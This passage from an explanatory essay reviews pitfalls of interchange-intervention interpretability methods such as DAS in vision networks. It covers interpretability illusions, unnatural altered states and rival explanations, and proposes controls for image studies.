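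### What a linear alignment assumes

One response is to allow only rotations. A rotation can't store a separate result for every mixture of two images, because it applies the same weighted sums to every state. The Pythia results support this restriction. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear alignments came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

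The published swaps in image networks use either fixed regions or linear directions, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine their scores. But scores from linear alignments may also be misleading. They were sometimes higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear alignments too can learn part of the task. DAS had also scored above chance in untrained networks whose hidden layer was much larger than the input.

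Restricting the search to rotations assumes that a concept has its own directions, and that these are the same in every image. Suppose an image network stored "red" along one direction for squares and another for circles. A linear search for a single colour subspace would then do badly, even though the network represents colour. This could partly explain why shape and colour seemed less separable in DINO and MAE than in CLIP.

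A concept whose values form a curve is less of a problem. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Hue is also circular, so a single direction can't represent it, but a plane, which is a linear subspace, can.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear alignments when there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant features linearly, but they don't offer a general rule for how complex an alignment may be. In an image study, a linear alignment may therefore score low because it is the wrong kind of alignment, and a non-linear one may score high because of what the alignment itself has learned.

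### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Even a single linear direction can produce the right answers in an unexpected way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit passes x to the output, because the first varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

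The table shows two different swaps with a base of 1 and a source of 5.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| base with unit 3 from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| base with the sum of units 1 and 2 from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give 5, but in the last row the third unit keeps its old value. The sum of the first two units differs between base and source only because the first unit differs. Swapping the sum also changes the second unit, which raises the output. This works for every pair of numbers, so the IIA is 100 per cent.

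Makelov and colleagues propose splitting a learned direction into the part that the next layer's weights cancel and the rest. If a swap works only when it includes the cancelled part, we should doubt that the network uses the direction. They tried this on GPT-2 with the same kind of sentence task, looking for a direction that carries the order of the two names. The first column of figures shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100 per cent, the model no longer prefers either name on average.

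| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| all activations inside one MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without the cancelled part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without the cancelled part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, although replacing everything in the MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without the part that the MLP's output weights cancel. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this problem is most likely to occur inside MLPs, where many activations feed into a smaller output. In GPT-2, the output weights cancel at least 2,304 of an MLP's 3,072 dimensions. The smallest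 vision transformer in the original paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues has MLPs of the same size, so the same problem could arise there.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations often vary along directions that the next layer cancels, so a good direction can include a cancelled part.

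Their example is the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one to swap. Removing the cancelled part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer.

This result depends on the length of the vector, which is normally 1 for a swap along a direction. The reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but by our calculation it restores the full output of 5. The suspicious direction through units 1 and 2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. With only one output, the weights respond to a single direction, and both candidates become that direction once we remove the part of each that the weights cancel. The test therefore can't distinguish between them in this network, so it is a poor example for either side.

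Wu and colleagues also point out that we can describe the same network as computing x − x + x, with more than one copy of the input. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

The reply's best argument is that the IIA of 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 would normally count as a failure to find the variable, since the model completes 91.6 per cent of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues prefer the other measure because several components may contribute to the answer, and three with such an effect could together change it. That is reasonable when looking for small contributions, but because the IIA was low, this experiment doesn't show that a high IIA can be misleading. The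 copying network does show this, though only in a case built for the purpose.

Makelov and colleagues also fitted directions that changed a remembered fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. Many worked well, but each was fitted to just one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The student project on ResNet-18 has a milder form of the same weakness because it used only 60 pairs for each attribute.

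### States that no image produces

In the copying network, the swap gave the second unit a value of 2, which no input produces. Grant and colleagues show that swaps often create such states. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius r. If we take the first neuron's value from the rightmost point and the second's from the top point, the new state is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. Enough swaps will produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

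They also measured how far altered states were from natural ones in language models, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They tested three methods: adding an average difference between two groups, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. For all three, the distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples. Researchers have used closely related versions of all three methods on image models.

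An unnatural state isn't necessarily a problem. The swap in the AND network also created a combination that no input produces, and that was the purpose of the test. An unnatural state may also differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. Or later layers may use only the sign of each value, so an unusual combination of sizes doesn't affect them.

An altered state is harmful when it activates something that natural images leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that answers "A" if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Natural images of class A activate the first or second unit, and those of class B activate none of the three. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the two class B states turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then answers "A", as expected, but only because of the third unit, which is inactive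 for every natural image. A score based only on the answers would count this as a success, just as it would for the other class B state, where the same addition works through the first unit, as some real A images do.

Such a state can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, where a natural image would not give C. An image study could look for this by repeating a colour swap with different backgrounds and different objects nearby.

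### Comparing a swap with the real thing

Drawn images allow a direct comparison. If a swap should turn an orange square brown, we can draw the brown square and see whether the network's natural state for it resembles the altered one. Grant and colleagues do something similar for their models. They take natural states that have the values the swap should produce, average them to get h_target, and add a penalty to the usual DAS loss:

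Loss = DAS loss + ε × [½ ‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target)]

h_new is the state after the swap, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. With small values of ε, the altered states in the Alpaca experiment moved closer to natural ones with no loss of IIA.

In an artificial task with ten classes, the researchers trained an alignment using a version of the penalty alone. The average distance from natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, but IIA was 99.7 per cent with ordinary DAS and 99.9 per cent with the penalty, so it could hardly have shown which alignment produced more natural states. The difference mattered on classes left out of the search, where the alignment trained with the penalty did better. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance still doesn't guarantee that a swap uses the normal route.

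A software library for models that rate text, *reward-lens* (2026), automates a simpler check. It measures how far an altered state lies from the average natural state, taking into account how much natural states vary in each direction:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here a is the altered state, μ is the average natural state and Σ describes the natural variation. The library flags states with D above 2. It labels a flagged state harmful if the swap has at least a tenth of the effect of changing the whole input.

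Neither threshold would suit an image study without changes. If the 768 numbers in a vision transformer's token varied roughly normally, D would be about 28 for a typical natural token, so nearly every token would exceed 2. A better threshold would come from natural images that weren't used to calculate μ and Σ. The second rule would also call a successful swap harmful whenever its state was flagged, because a successful swap is supposed to have a large effect.

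### More than one explanation can pass

Even if none of these problems occurs and the IIA is 100 per cent, another high-level model may score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to test every possible group of neurons.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The researchers tested two candidate procedures, and both reached an IIA of 100 per cent. Each also fitted several different groups of neurons, so we can't tell from the score which procedure the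 network used or where in the network it was carried out.

They also worked in the other direction, first finding a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own and then interpreting its neurons. They found many such parts, each with several consistent interpretations.

These tasks have very few possible inputs, which limits how many ways two procedures can disagree. An image task has many more inputs on which to compare them. But an image network also has far more places to search for a match, and learning a subspace adds more ways to find one, so we can't assume that larger networks have fewer rival explanations.

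Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If two high-level models both predict what the network will do after any change we care about, either is good enough for that purpose. This view works well for someone who only wants to correct a classifier's errors. It is less satisfactory if the claim is that the network compares shape and colour separately, because another model might predict equally well without comparing them separately.

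Such claims need to be compared with specific rivals, so a study should state which rivals its swaps can refute. A list of rivals can also leave out the true model, as void certificates show.

### Controls for an image study

The most direct test of whether the search itself produces the high score is to repeat it on an untrained network with random weights, keeping the layer, the number of directions and the training pairs the same. If the untrained network scores nearly as high, the original score is little evidence of what the trained network learned.

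A related control keeps the trained network but makes the rule arbitrary. We could divide 16 colours into two random groups and train the search to make the answer depend on the group. We wouldn't expect the network to represent these groups, so a high score would mean that the search can impose a rule the network hadn't learned. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers have adapted this idea from probes to causal tests of language models.

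Held-out attribute values are a stricter test than new pairs of images. With 16 colours, we might train the rotation on 12 and score it on the other four. In the equivalent test on Pythia, the alignments worked for familiar names but failed for new ones.

We also have to check that the swap leaves other concepts unchanged. Suppose the base image contains an orange square and the source image contains a brown circle. After a colour swap, the network should treat the orange square as a brown square. We can test this with two versions of the base image. The network should answer "same" if the second object is a brown square and "different" if it is a brown circle. If the swap has also moved shape, both answers will be wrong.

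Finally, the score needs a baseline. In the pointer puzzle, a swap that does nothing scores about 63 per cent. We can place any IIA on a scale where such a swap scores 0 and a perfect alignment scores 1:

adjusted score = (IIA − do-nothing score) ÷ (1 − do-nothing score)

It also helps to report the score for replacing the layer's entire state. If that score is as high as the one for the learned subspace, the test pairs don't lower the score for copying more than the concept being tested.

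The table covers three studies that score swaps in image networks against a high-level model. It shows to what extent each study includes these controls, as far as we can tell from what it reports.

| Control | Pointer puzzle (Geiger and colleagues) | Three invented classes (Bunnapradist) | Same-different tasks (Lepori and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained network | no | no | no |
| held-out attribute values | digits withheld from certain positions | no | partly, by inserting new colour and shape vectors |
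| other concepts unchanged | included, but not scored separately | no | partly, with source objects that differ in both attributes |
| do-nothing score | not reported | 0 by design | 0 by design |
| distance from natural states | no | no | no |

The first control matters less for the pointer study than for the other studies, because the researchers fixed the alignment in advance. However, the study's best scores come from networks that they had trained to fit the high-level model. Lepori and colleagues also used two controls that are not in the table: discrimination pairs with the same answer before the swap, and swaps from the wrong object.

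Some studies without a full high-level model also have useful controls, such as the held-out hue shift in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* and the random regions that Wang and Lu replaced. Lepori and colleagues could easily add two controls to the same-different experiments with the images they already have. They could repeat the experiments on an untrained network and measure how far the intervened states are from natural ones.
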